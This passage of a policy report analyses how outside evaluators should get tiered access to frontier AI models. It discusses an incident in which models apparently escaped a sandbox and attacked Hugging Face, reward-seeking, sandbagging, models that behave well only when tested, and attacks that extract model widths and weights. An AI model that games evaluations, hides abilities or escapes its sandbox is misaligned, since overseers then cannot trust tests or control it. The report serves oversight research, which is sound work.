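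But this argument supports testing models earlier, which evaluators can do without working in the developer's offices. Apollo's own proposal for training-run assessments includes tests in which outsiders query intermediate snapshots through an API without seeing any training data. Running the right test on the right snapshot in the spring might have revealed that the models would break out of their environment.

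It is less clear whether evaluators would have thought of the right test. GovAI describes Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that showed a strong propensity to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests had detected no severe misalignment in it. So a behavioural test can reveal the tendency if it includes a suitable scenario, but people wrote this scenario after the real attack, when they knew what to look for.

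There were also earlier signs of the underlying motive. METR and Redwood identified wanting to understand how the scoring program worked as one of the models' main motivations. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had become more reward-seeking during training, and GovAI thinks later models never fully lost the tendency. An outsider could have found signs of it in a finished model. Those signs would have been a reason for caution with the next model, but not enough to predict that it would attack another company.

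The stronger reason for access inside the company is that the incident also required a flaw in the sandbox. An evaluator who queries a model through an ordinary API never uses the sandbox, so they can't find such a flaw. Somebody has to inspect the sandbox or instruct a capable model to try to escape from it.

Even so, embedded evaluators might well have missed the flaw. OpenAI's own employees had all the access they needed and did not fix it in time. If an embedded team could examine a fifth of the company's test environments and would notice a serious flaw half the time, its chance of finding this one would have been 10%. A longer stay would let the team examine more environments, and better methods would help it notice more of the flaws in them. As of September, GovAI knew of no embedded assessment that had tested a developer's sandboxes and agent permissions in this way, and none of OpenAI's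 four November agreements focuses mainly on sandboxes or permissions.

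## Whether the stakes can be judged before access is granted

A sliding scale requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is before evaluators get access to it. The central objection is that this is circular, because people may be unable to tell how dangerous a model is without the access that the scale reserves for dangerous models.

The objection succeeds if the level of access depends on an estimate of risk, the estimate depends on tests done with shallow access, and those tests miss the property that makes a model dangerous. A dangerous model and a harmless one then get the same estimate and the same level of access, so evaluators never get the deeper access they would need to tell them apart. This circularity does not arise if the estimate is based on something other than the model's behaviour in tests.

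Existing arrangements come close to this pattern. Charnock and colleagues suggest their lightest access level for models that pose "low systemic risk", so somebody has to judge the risk beforehand. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* (April 2025) says the company's confidence had until then rested on tests showing that its models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. That confidence was reasonable as long as the models were doing their best on the tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's code of practice waives outside evaluation for a model already proven comparably safe, so an earlier finding of safety can prevent the test that might have overturned it.

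Kwon and Casper describe a legal version of this circular problem. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that it has authority over the company, but it often can't demand this information until it has done so. If the company uses the model only internally, the regulator may not even know there is anything to ask about.

### Six possible triggers

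How serious the circularity is depends on what triggers deeper access.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, and partly its cloud provider | Before and during training | Misses abilities that come from elsewhere |
| Measured capability | The developer and evaluators | Once there is a model to test | A model can score below its real ability |
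| Sector of use | The organisation deploying the system | When the use begins | The developer may not know, and uses change |
| Number of users | The developer, and roughly the public | After release | Misses internal use and rare but dangerous users |
| Internal use | The developer | Often long before release | Outsiders get no signal |
| Incidents | The developer, and sometimes the victims | After something has gone wrong | Often too late |

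Training compute has the great advantage that a model can't influence it by behaving well. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing compute thresholds ignore the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding an existing one, or using more computation for each answer. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts or reasons for longer.

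Thresholds also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times today's largest run would be reached in about 20 months. Regulators rely on companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check that a company has disclosed every relevant run. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but not as a complete system. That seems right, because they can separate frontier models from small ones but can't identify which frontier model has hidden problems.

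Measured capability is a more direct indicator of the stakes, but measuring it depends most heavily on the access still being decided. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, note that tests of a strategic model can establish a lower bound on its abilities but not an upper one. A low score is therefore a poor reason to withhold deeper access, though a high score is a good reason to grant it. General benchmarks can also miss a model that is mediocre overall but dangerous in one field because of its training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for specific risks to catch such models.

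The sector and the number of users don't depend on how a model behaves in tests. But a developer that sells general access may not know that a customer has built a medical tool. User numbers measure exposure, which matters for small harms that affect many people. They are much less useful for judging the risk from weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm, or from an internal agent with 30 users and permission to launch training runs.

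*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that companies can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, so release comes too late to trigger a review of internal use. Internal use may also have no clear start, because staff can gradually come to rely on an experimental system while engineers retrain it and add tools. Kwon and Casper observe that state laws mention "extensive" internal use without defining it, and that companies largely decide for themselves which changes are material. A series of daily changes could therefore transform a system without any one of them prompting a review. Giving a model a new permission would be a clearer trigger. For example, a company could be required to notify evaluators before a model can first modify production code or start a training run, and auditors could check this against the company's access logs.

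Incidents provide strong evidence, but a company may learn of them only after the damage, and their value as a trigger for access depends on how they are defined. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's mandatory reporting rules, which focus on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Near misses would be more useful, since an agent that tries and fails to leave its sandbox provides a warning without causing harm.

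### Checks of the model and checks of the use

Suppose a homework helper and a hospital's triage program run on the same model. If the model has a backdoor, both products have it. Evaluators can test each version of the model once for backdoors, hidden abilities and help with weapons, and the results are relevant to every product built on it. But they can't learn from the model alone how often the triage program makes a patient with a heart attack wait, whether it does worse for some groups, or whether nurses can overrule it. Those checks have to be done for each use, and for the triage program they require patient records, the program's settings and visits to the hospital. The hospital has to provide most of that access.

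Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this division. They varied an auditor's access to a model, the number of queries, and the size of the neural network that the auditor trained to analyse the results. In one task, the auditor estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and a larger network helped most, and access to internals added little. In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported a classifier's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. Access to internals was decisive here, because faking several layers of activations consistently is harder than changing an answer. The classifiers in both tasks were small and artificial, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models, but the reasons for the difference probably still apply.

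An auditor checking the triage program for unequal treatment should therefore ask for more data before asking for activations. For the homework helper, a light check of the use may be enough, but only if someone has thoroughly examined the underlying model. If access depended only on the deployment, its low stakes would justify a shallow look at a model that a hospital could start using tomorrow. The depth of the model checks should instead depend on the most dangerous use the model's availability allows, including use by someone who gets past its safeguards.

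### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of models have some hidden dangerous property. An evaluation through an API catches half of them, a deep evaluation catches 90%, and neither raises false alarms. These figures are illustrative. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous and *s* is the share of those that the evaluation catches, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is

P(dangerous | pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

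The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, for the API evaluation and 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%, for the deep evaluation. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The API evaluation finds 50 of them and the deep evaluation finds 90, so deep access raises the chance of finding a dangerous model by 0.04 per model evaluated. If deep access costs an extra $1 million per model and the company acts on every finding, it pays for itself when a missed danger would cause more than $25 million of harm.

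Now suppose that dangerous models can recognise the API evaluation and behave well throughout it. The evaluators don't know this and still believe the API evaluation catches half of all dangerous models. A model passes, and they have to decide whether to pay for a deep evaluation. Missing a dangerous model would cause $20 million of harm.

| | What the evaluators believe | What is true |
|---|---|---|
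| Dangerous models that the API evaluation catches | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that this model is dangerous | 5.3% | 10% |
| Chance that a deep evaluation would reveal a danger | 4.2% | 9% |
| Expected harm prevented | $840,000 | $1.8 million |
| Extra cost | $1 million | $1 million |

The evaluators turn down a deep evaluation worth nearly twice its cost, because they trusted a pass that told them nothing.

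If a miss would cause $1 billion of harm, however, both columns favour deep access. A model that hides only its intentions therefore misleads evaluators about the tier in a fairly narrow range of cases, provided they know how much damage it could do. Hidden abilities are a much worse problem, and the circularity objection is strongest for them, because evaluators also estimate the potential harm from the model's test scores. If a model that could cause $1 billion of harm scores like one that could cause $5 million, the evaluators will value a deep evaluation at about $210,000 when it is really worth $90 million.

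More queries may not reveal whether a model is misaligned. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time regardless of the circumstances, passing 1,000 tests reduces the odds that the assistant is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it can behave well only during tests, so the odds stay at 50:50. If it can't tell them apart at all, and gains nothing from behaving well, its best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would introduce about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 real uses.

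In a harder case, the assistant is usually unsure whether it is being tested, but real use sometimes contains an unmistakable sign that it isn't a test. The assistant can then behave perfectly until it sees such a sign, and extra tests won't catch it. Varying the tests may not help either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if a model adopts a single strategy once it suspects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more than that strategy does.

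*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that distinguishes sandbagging from real inability using only the sequence of a model's results. If the test worked on frontier models, evaluators could detect the need for deeper access without already having it. But the paper studies a simplified decision problem, and a model that imitates a weaker one as convincingly as Cedar did in the sandbagging game may leave no unusual pattern in its results.

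The 90% for deep evaluations is also generous. Even when a model hasn't learned to evade tools that read its activations, those tools may work only on the kind of danger they were built for. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on the outputs and activations of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how reliably the detectors scored lies above honest answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the most data and access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, extra access made the results worse. If a deep evaluation caught only 60% of dangerous models, it would add 0.01 instead of 0.04, and a miss would have to cause $100 million of harm to justify the cost.

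### Escalation after warning signs

In the worked example, granting deeper access only to models that fail an initial API evaluation would not find any of the 50 dangerous models that the evaluation missed, because those models all passed. The models that fail are already known to be dangerous, and deeper access to them would only help explain the failures.

Escalation works better if the warning signs come from outside the test result. For example, a model might score much worse than its training compute would predict, or lose an ability between two snapshots. Such signs will produce false alarms, as they did in the sandbagging game, but a false alarm that leads only to a closer look does far less harm than one that blocks a release.

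GovAI lists other events that could prompt a review, including large gains in capability, more computation per answer, new tools, changes to monitoring and the failure of a safety control. Many of these are visible only inside the company, so outsiders depend on it to report them, and the two may disagree about whether a change matters. Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring, which would reduce this dependence for changes that show up through an API but wouldn't detect a new permission given to an internal agent.

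OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a two-stage design in which automated evaluations keep up with frequent changes to the company's models, and experts carry out "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measure the right things. This is a good use of deep access if the experts also examine models whose automated results look normal.

### Random deep audits

When some models are chosen at random, doing well on a screening test doesn't lower a model's chance of being among them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses the same idea on a smaller scale. It trains an AI auditor alongside the AI it checks, and adds hidden random reviews of outputs the auditor didn't flag, so that errors it missed can still be found.

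The chance that random audits catch a persistent flaw is

1 − (1 − d × m/n)ᶜ

Here each audit covers *m* of *n* items, *d* is the chance that an audit detects a flaw in an item it covers, and *c* is the number of rounds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this formula to data protection. An auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and detects 80% of the faults in them has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three years. If one in five frontier models got a deep evaluation that catches 90% of flaws, the chance of catching a given flaw would be 18% for a single model and about 63% if the flaw persisted through five releases.

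Those odds may discourage a company from cutting corners, since it expects to release more models and has a reputation to lose. But they are poor protection against a single catastrophic model, which would go without a deep evaluation four times out of five. Random audits are better suited to things a company has in large numbers, such as training environments, agent permissions and internal variants of a model.

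Larger fines can't replace frequent audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* describes a well-known paradox in inspection theory, in which the auditor responds to a higher penalty by inspecting less often, and compliance in equilibrium depends only on the auditor's own costs and rewards. Fixing the audit rate in advance would avoid this, because the auditor couldn't inspect less often when violations seemed unlikely.

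Auditors can choose models at random and still announce the audit in advance. Surprise is useful for checking a company's practices, because staff can tidy up documents and rehearse answers before a visit. It matters less for a fixed copy of a model, because staff can't quickly change its activations. GovAI notes that unannounced visits are standard in nuclear safeguards and food hygiene, but that they might force an AI developer to vet visitors at short notice or pause a large training run. Auditors could instead give a company a month's notice of which model they had picked, as long as the company had already saved a copy that it couldn't alter.

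### A deep minimum, with allowance for doubt

Another remedy is to give evaluators deep access to every model above a threshold that doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. Training compute could set the threshold despite its faults, with a second criterion for models that reach similar performance by other means. Some harmless models would then get expensive evaluations. Brundage and colleagues mention letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions, but an exemption based on low test scores would again make access depend on test behaviour.

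The EU code's exemption for comparably safe models carries a similar risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of Claude together. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little specific work left to do on them. It is sensible to infer that weaker models are safe from the safety of a stronger relative, but the inference is only as reliable as the stronger model's evaluation. If that evaluation was shallow, all three models could share an undetected flaw. A deep evaluation of the largest model would therefore be a fair condition for lighter checks of the others.

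The tier could also depend on how unsure evaluators are, as well as on their best estimate of the risk. In the worked example, suppose they think the API evaluation is equally likely to catch half of dangerous models or none, which averages to 25%. A model that passes then has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous instead of 5.3%, and deep access pays for itself at $15.4 million of harm instead of $25 million.

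Uncertainty about a model's abilities can matter even more. If evaluators are 95% sure that a model could cause at most $5 million of harm, but see a 5% chance that it is hiding the ability to cause $1 billion, the probability-weighted average is about $55 million. Under the original assumptions, that average makes deep access worth an extra $1 million, even though the most likely estimate of harm is far too low to justify it.

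Anyone can claim to be unsure under this approach, so the rule has to specify what evidence would reduce the doubt. A deep evaluation of a close predecessor should count, and so should random audits that find nothing the screening missed. But even if deep evaluations were perfect, 20 clean audits would still be compatible with dangers in up to 14% of the models that pass screening, and frontier companies release too few models for such audits to resolve the doubt quickly. For now, a low test score shouldn't be enough to move a new frontier model to a lower tier. Evaluators could reasonably get less access to a small update of a model they have already studied in depth, if its tools and permissions stay the same.

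## The security risks of each tier

Giving evaluators deep access to every new frontier model would bring more people close to its weights, the weak points in its safeguards and its training methods. The tiers differ in what could leak and in whether the developer could repair the damage. A developer can cancel a login in minutes and may be able to patch a filter in days, but it can't take back stolen weights or a leaked trade secret.

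| Access | What someone could take or misuse | Who would want it | What the developer could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, including a helpful-only model | Dangerous help, jailbreaks, text for training an imitation | Criminals, states, rivals | Cancel the login, patch the filters |
| Grey-box | Architectural details, weaknesses in the filters | Rivals, people planning attacks | Change the interface, patch the filters |
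| White-box | A working copy of the model, if the weights get out | States, criminal groups, rivals | Almost nothing |
| Outside-the-box | Training methods, security arrangements | Rivals, states | Change the security arrangements, but not recover the methods |

### Misuse through an evaluator's login

Even the lightest access level that Charnock and colleagues describe includes a helpful-only model, which carries one of the more obvious risks. They point out that a malicious evaluator could ask it for help with a cyberattack. Anyone who stole an evaluator's password could do the same. Hurel and colleagues cite a criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool to automate reconnaissance, password theft and break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. That tool was an ordinary product, and a helpful-only version of a stronger model would refuse far fewer requests.

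Misuse through an account ends when the developer closes it, and the developer can record every query until then. These controls limit a campaign that needs the model every day, but they help much less if a single conversation gives someone a workable plan for a weapon.

Someone with a login could also train an imitation of the model on its answers. In 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through large-scale automated querying. Paying customers can attempt this too, so giving evaluators a login adds little to the risk unless they also see the raw chain of thought. Developers often hide the chain of thought from customers, and it would probably make better training material than the answers alone.

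Evaluators' own findings are sensitive too. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model and test its safety classifiers will learn which attacks get past them, and a universal jailbreak may be short enough to leak in a single email. A leak is most dangerous before the developer has blocked the attack, but even afterward the same attack may work on other models. Denying evaluators access wouldn't remove the flaws, though, and an attacker might find them first.

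### Why output scores reveal a model's width

Grey-box access can expose details of a model's architecture. At its last step, a language model takes a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix *W* to get the logits *z*:

z = Wh = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and its columns are *w*₁ to *w*_d, where *d* is the model's width. A new prompt changes the numbers in *h* but not the columns. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same *d* columns, so any number of these lists spans at most *d* dimensions.

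Suppose a tiny model has a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The first two logits always determine the other two, so every list of logits the model produces lies on the same plane. An observer could work out from these lists that the hidden state's width is two without seeing the hidden state. The same property holds on a larger scale in real models, such as versions of Meta's LLaMA, which had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Log-probabilities reveal almost as much, because each list of them is a list of logits with the same number subtracted from every entry, which adds at most one dimension.

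In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. Finding the width cost about $1 for ada (1,024) and about $2 for babbage (2,048). Recovering the whole last matrix of these two models, up to an unknown linear transformation, cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, finding the width cost $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the matrices of those two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them.

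OpenAI asked them not to publish the GPT-3.5 widths. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and estimated a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive, so these prices no longer apply.

The attack did little harm. A model's width gives rivals a clue to its total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer. In a model with LLAMA 65B's dimensions, that layer's matrix would hold about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model's total, which is not enough to run the model.

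Finlayson and colleagues see the leak as partly useful. The space that a model's outputs occupy works as a signature, so outsiders could use it to check which model a service is running and whether the provider has updated it without saying so. Evaluators need this kind of check to tell whether the public gets the model they tested. A developer that withholds log-probabilities from evaluators to hide its model's width therefore weakens oversight considerably to protect a minor secret.

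### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, concentrates on the weights because they combine the results of all the expensive steps in building a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights would need only the architecture, which the file may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running such a model below half a cent per thousand tokens.

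A developer can stop a customer from misusing a model because every query passes through the developer's servers. A stolen model runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can't refuse requests, monitor use or install a better filter. Copying the model leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft for a long time. Even if the developer finds and deletes one copy, others may remain.

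A thief's advantage may still be temporary. If another company publishes an equally capable open-weight model six months later, the thief has had a six-month lead, which could be long enough for a serious cyber campaign.

Evaluators can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model's weights, but a badly designed interface can leak them. RAND warns that an engineer who can run a model with any loss function could easily use this to extract its weights. Charnock and colleagues' deepest access level permits custom loss functions, so that permission needs particular care. Much popular interpretability software also gives users full access to the weights, which RAND's stricter security levels rule out.

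### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a security level with the same number, which describes the protection needed against it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes for the theft of training methods.

| Class and level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget up to |
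|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

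The figures in the third row describe a syndicate. An insider has less money and expertise but starts with access. A dishonest evaluator would fit the description of an insider, so a company that lets outsiders work with its model's internals should aim for at least Security Level 3.

Even an honest evaluator can unknowingly help a state. RAND explains that a recruiter can pose as someone else and invent a cause that suits the target. For instance, the recruiter might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast about a plan that would supposedly slow it down. This might work on people who became evaluators because they worry about AI.

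In 2024, RAND judged that companies could not yet achieve Security Level 5 and expected them to need help from national security agencies to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed a first set of requirements. Until companies can meet such requirements, the most capable states could plausibly steal a model even if no evaluator has access to it.

### Training secrets and evaluators who work for rivals

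Outside-the-box access reveals how a company builds its models. Better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to research that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, whereas a stolen training method requires chips, data and engineers but can improve every model the thief trains. Stealing methods would therefore mostly help a rival developer or a state with its own AI industry, though some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team to apply to a publicly available one.

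A valuable method may take only a few sentences to explain, so an evaluator could remember it and repeat it in conversation. Limits on downloads wouldn't prevent that. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked leaks through people as their greatest concern. They considered some routes, including former employees and exposed passwords, feasible even for amateurs.

The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know everything. This conflicts with a thorough audit, because an auditor looking for something the company might be hiding has to compare records from different teams and could become one of the few people who know everything. At the highest level of protection in the 2026 RAND report, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments. A company could assign a separate auditor to each one, but those auditors might miss a problem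 that they could see only by combining their evidence.

Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several companies could also accidentally carry unwritten knowledge from one developer to another. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator might learn at one company that a new training method makes models hide their reasoning, then ask at the next company whether anyone has checked for this effect. The question could prevent an accident, but it could also reveal to a rival that the method exists.

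Banning evaluators from using anything they learned elsewhere would make experienced evaluators less useful. Evaluators shared between developers probably pose a small risk compared with employees whom rivals hire, though the risk grows if the evaluators can read training code.

### Leaks through trusted outsiders

The closest precedent in AI is the leak of LLaMA. In February 2023, Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. The leak is strong evidence against sending copies of a model to evaluators. It is only weak evidence against letting them work on the developer's machines, because Meta had let the model leave its own servers.

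In a second case, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's models. Business Insider reported the lapse and found no evidence that anyone had misused the material.

Other industries have clearer examples of attackers getting in through an outsider. RAND describes how hackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential to enter the US government's personnel office, in a breach that affected tens of millions of records. In 2022, other hackers got into Okta, a company that manages logins, through one of its vendors, and from there gained access to 366 companies.

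These outsiders were contractors and suppliers, not auditors, so nobody can calculate a leak rate for evaluators from these incidents. The incidents do show that an organisation's security can depend on a much smaller partner. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models, so the public record is also incomplete.

### How much evaluators add to existing exposure

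Some developers may already expose their weights so widely that giving a few evaluators access would add little risk. *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, mentions that researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. A company that allows this doesn't meet even RAND's Security Level 2, which confines weights to servers.

At Security Level 3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. It would not let any third-party service access the weights. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

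The six evaluators who raised expected leaks by 0.6% among 1,000 employees would raise them by 12% in a group of 50. But the company with the smaller group isn't taking a bigger risk by admitting them. The percentage is higher only because it has already restricted its own staff. The added probability of a leak is roughly

ℓ = n × t × r

where *n* is the number of evaluators, *t* is the time they have access in years, and *r* is each person's chance of causing a leak in a year. If *r* is 1 in 10,000, six evaluators who stay for four months add a risk of 1 in 5,000 at either company. If hackers target them and make them five times as likely as employees to cause a leak, the added risk is 1 in 1,000. These rates are invented, because nobody has published real ones.

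The security risk can be higher than the number of people with access suggests. Each evaluation organisation may have its own email system, laptops and administrators, so four organisations with two people each could be riskier than one with eight. Anthropic avoided some of this risk by giving METR's staff company equipment.

Evaluators can also make theft less likely by finding security flaws. In the same example, 1,000 employees create an expected 0.1 leaks a year. If the evaluators' advice reduced that by 1%, it would prevent 0.001 leaks a year, five times the risk the evaluators added in the first case. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring suggests such a benefit is realistic.

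### When the danger and the exposure rise together

The models that most need inspection are also the ones whose theft would do the most harm. This is a better argument for restricting access than a general fear of leaks, because it applies most strongly to the models that inspectors would access most deeply under a sliding scale.

The earlier test for whether deeper access is worthwhile counted expected losses from leaks as part of its cost. If they are written separately, the condition is

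p × d × H > C + ℓ × k × H

As before, *p* × *d* is the added chance of finding a danger and *H* is the harm from missing it. *C* now covers only ordinary costs, and *k* is the harm from a stolen copy as a multiple of *H*. The condition can be rearranged as

(p × d − k × ℓ) × H > C

In the earlier example, *p* × *d* was 0.001 and deeper access cost $500,000. With a leak risk of 1 in 5,000 and equal harm from a leak and a missed flaw, deeper access becomes worthwhile when that harm exceeds $625 million, up from $500 million. But a thief can run the model without filters or monitoring, so a leak could be much worse than a missed flaw in a supervised product. If it is five times as bad, the expected harm from a leak equals the expected harm that deeper access prevents, and no stakes are high enough to justify the access. If it is more than five times as bad, higher stakes strengthen the case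 against access.

The risk of a leak may also increase with the model's abilities. A state is unlikely to spend $10 million to steal a model that writes mediocre code, but it might well spend that much to steal one that can break into power grids. Precautions that kept evaluators' access to the first model secure could fail for the second, while the evaluators' methods might be no better at finding its flaws.

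Such a state could still target the company's employees if the company turned evaluators away. A developer that can't protect a model once six more people have supervised access probably can't prevent theft through its own staff either. That would be a reason to doubt whether the company should have the model at all. An uninspected model can also be a security risk, since one with bad goals might try to copy its weights out of the company.

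The calculation therefore depends heavily on ℓ, the added chance of a leak. A developer can change how evaluators access the model and what they can take away, but it can't easily change how much harm a powerful model could do in the wrong hands.

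## Ways to give deep access without handing over the model

A developer can lower that chance by keeping the weights where they are and having evaluators send their experiments to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can allow deeper scrutiny, but it also reports that what anyone has put in place falls short of what is possible. Four methods are available, and they protect different things.

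| Method | What evaluators can do | What they can't see or take | Can the developer see the prompts? | Whom evaluators must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box interface | Read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune | The weights | Yes | The developer |
| Secure enclave | Run code that both sides have approved | The weights | No | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Check that a stated result is correct | The weights | Usually | Whoever confirms that the proof covers the right model |
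| On-site room | Almost anything, including reading code and records | Copies | Usually | The developer, for what it brings into the room |

### White-box interfaces

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service for open-weight models, already works this way. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes a few lines of Python that name a layer and what to do there. The software turns these lines into a graph of operations and sends it to the server, which inserts the operations into the model's own computation and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, three lines of code activate three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie".

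Researchers can also use the service to compute gradients and change weights. A developer of a closed model couldn't offer that much freedom without checks, because similar code could make the server save the weights.

Blocking such requests isn't enough, because activations can give weights away. Many steps in a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get a new list *y*. Someone who collects enough pairs can place them side by side as the columns of two matrices, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

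Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹

If the weight matrix *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, anyone who has 8,192 linearly independent inputs and their outputs can calculate all 67 million weights, apart from rounding errors. Each token supplies one input and its output, so one long document could be enough. An interface should therefore never return both the inputs and the outputs of the same matrix.

*vLLM-Lens*, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, avoids this particular leak because it reads only the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. It is also fast, so the computation required is a poor reason to refuse to let evaluators use probes. On 16 H100 chips, it applied three lie-detection probes to 371 samples from Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, in less than four and a half minutes.

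The main weakness of an interface is that the developer controls everything behind it. The developer can read the evaluators' prompts, run a different model or alter the activations before returning them. It could also fine-tune the model for fewer steps than the evaluators asked for, so that a suppressed ability seemed absent. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for clients to check that a provider carried out each step of fine-tuning correctly.

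### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. It also computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, then signs the full set to produce a report called an attestation.

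Before the evaluators send any prompts or the developer sends the weights, each side compares the fingerprints with those of software it has inspected. After the evaluation runs, the enclave releases the agreed results, shuts down and destroys the key. *TRUCE* (2024) describes another option, in which a third organisation could host both the model and the prompts, but both sides would then have to trust that organisation completely.

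Enclaves still require some trust, because the cloud provider and the chip maker could defeat the protection if they colluded. An attestation shows only which software is running, so someone still has to check that the software is harmless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns developers never to trust data that the fingerprints don't cover. For example, a settings file left out of the fingerprint could make approved software behave in unapproved ways.

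### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, to test an enclave on an H100 chip. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It was very small, using GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture.

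Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, but neither had secrets at risk.

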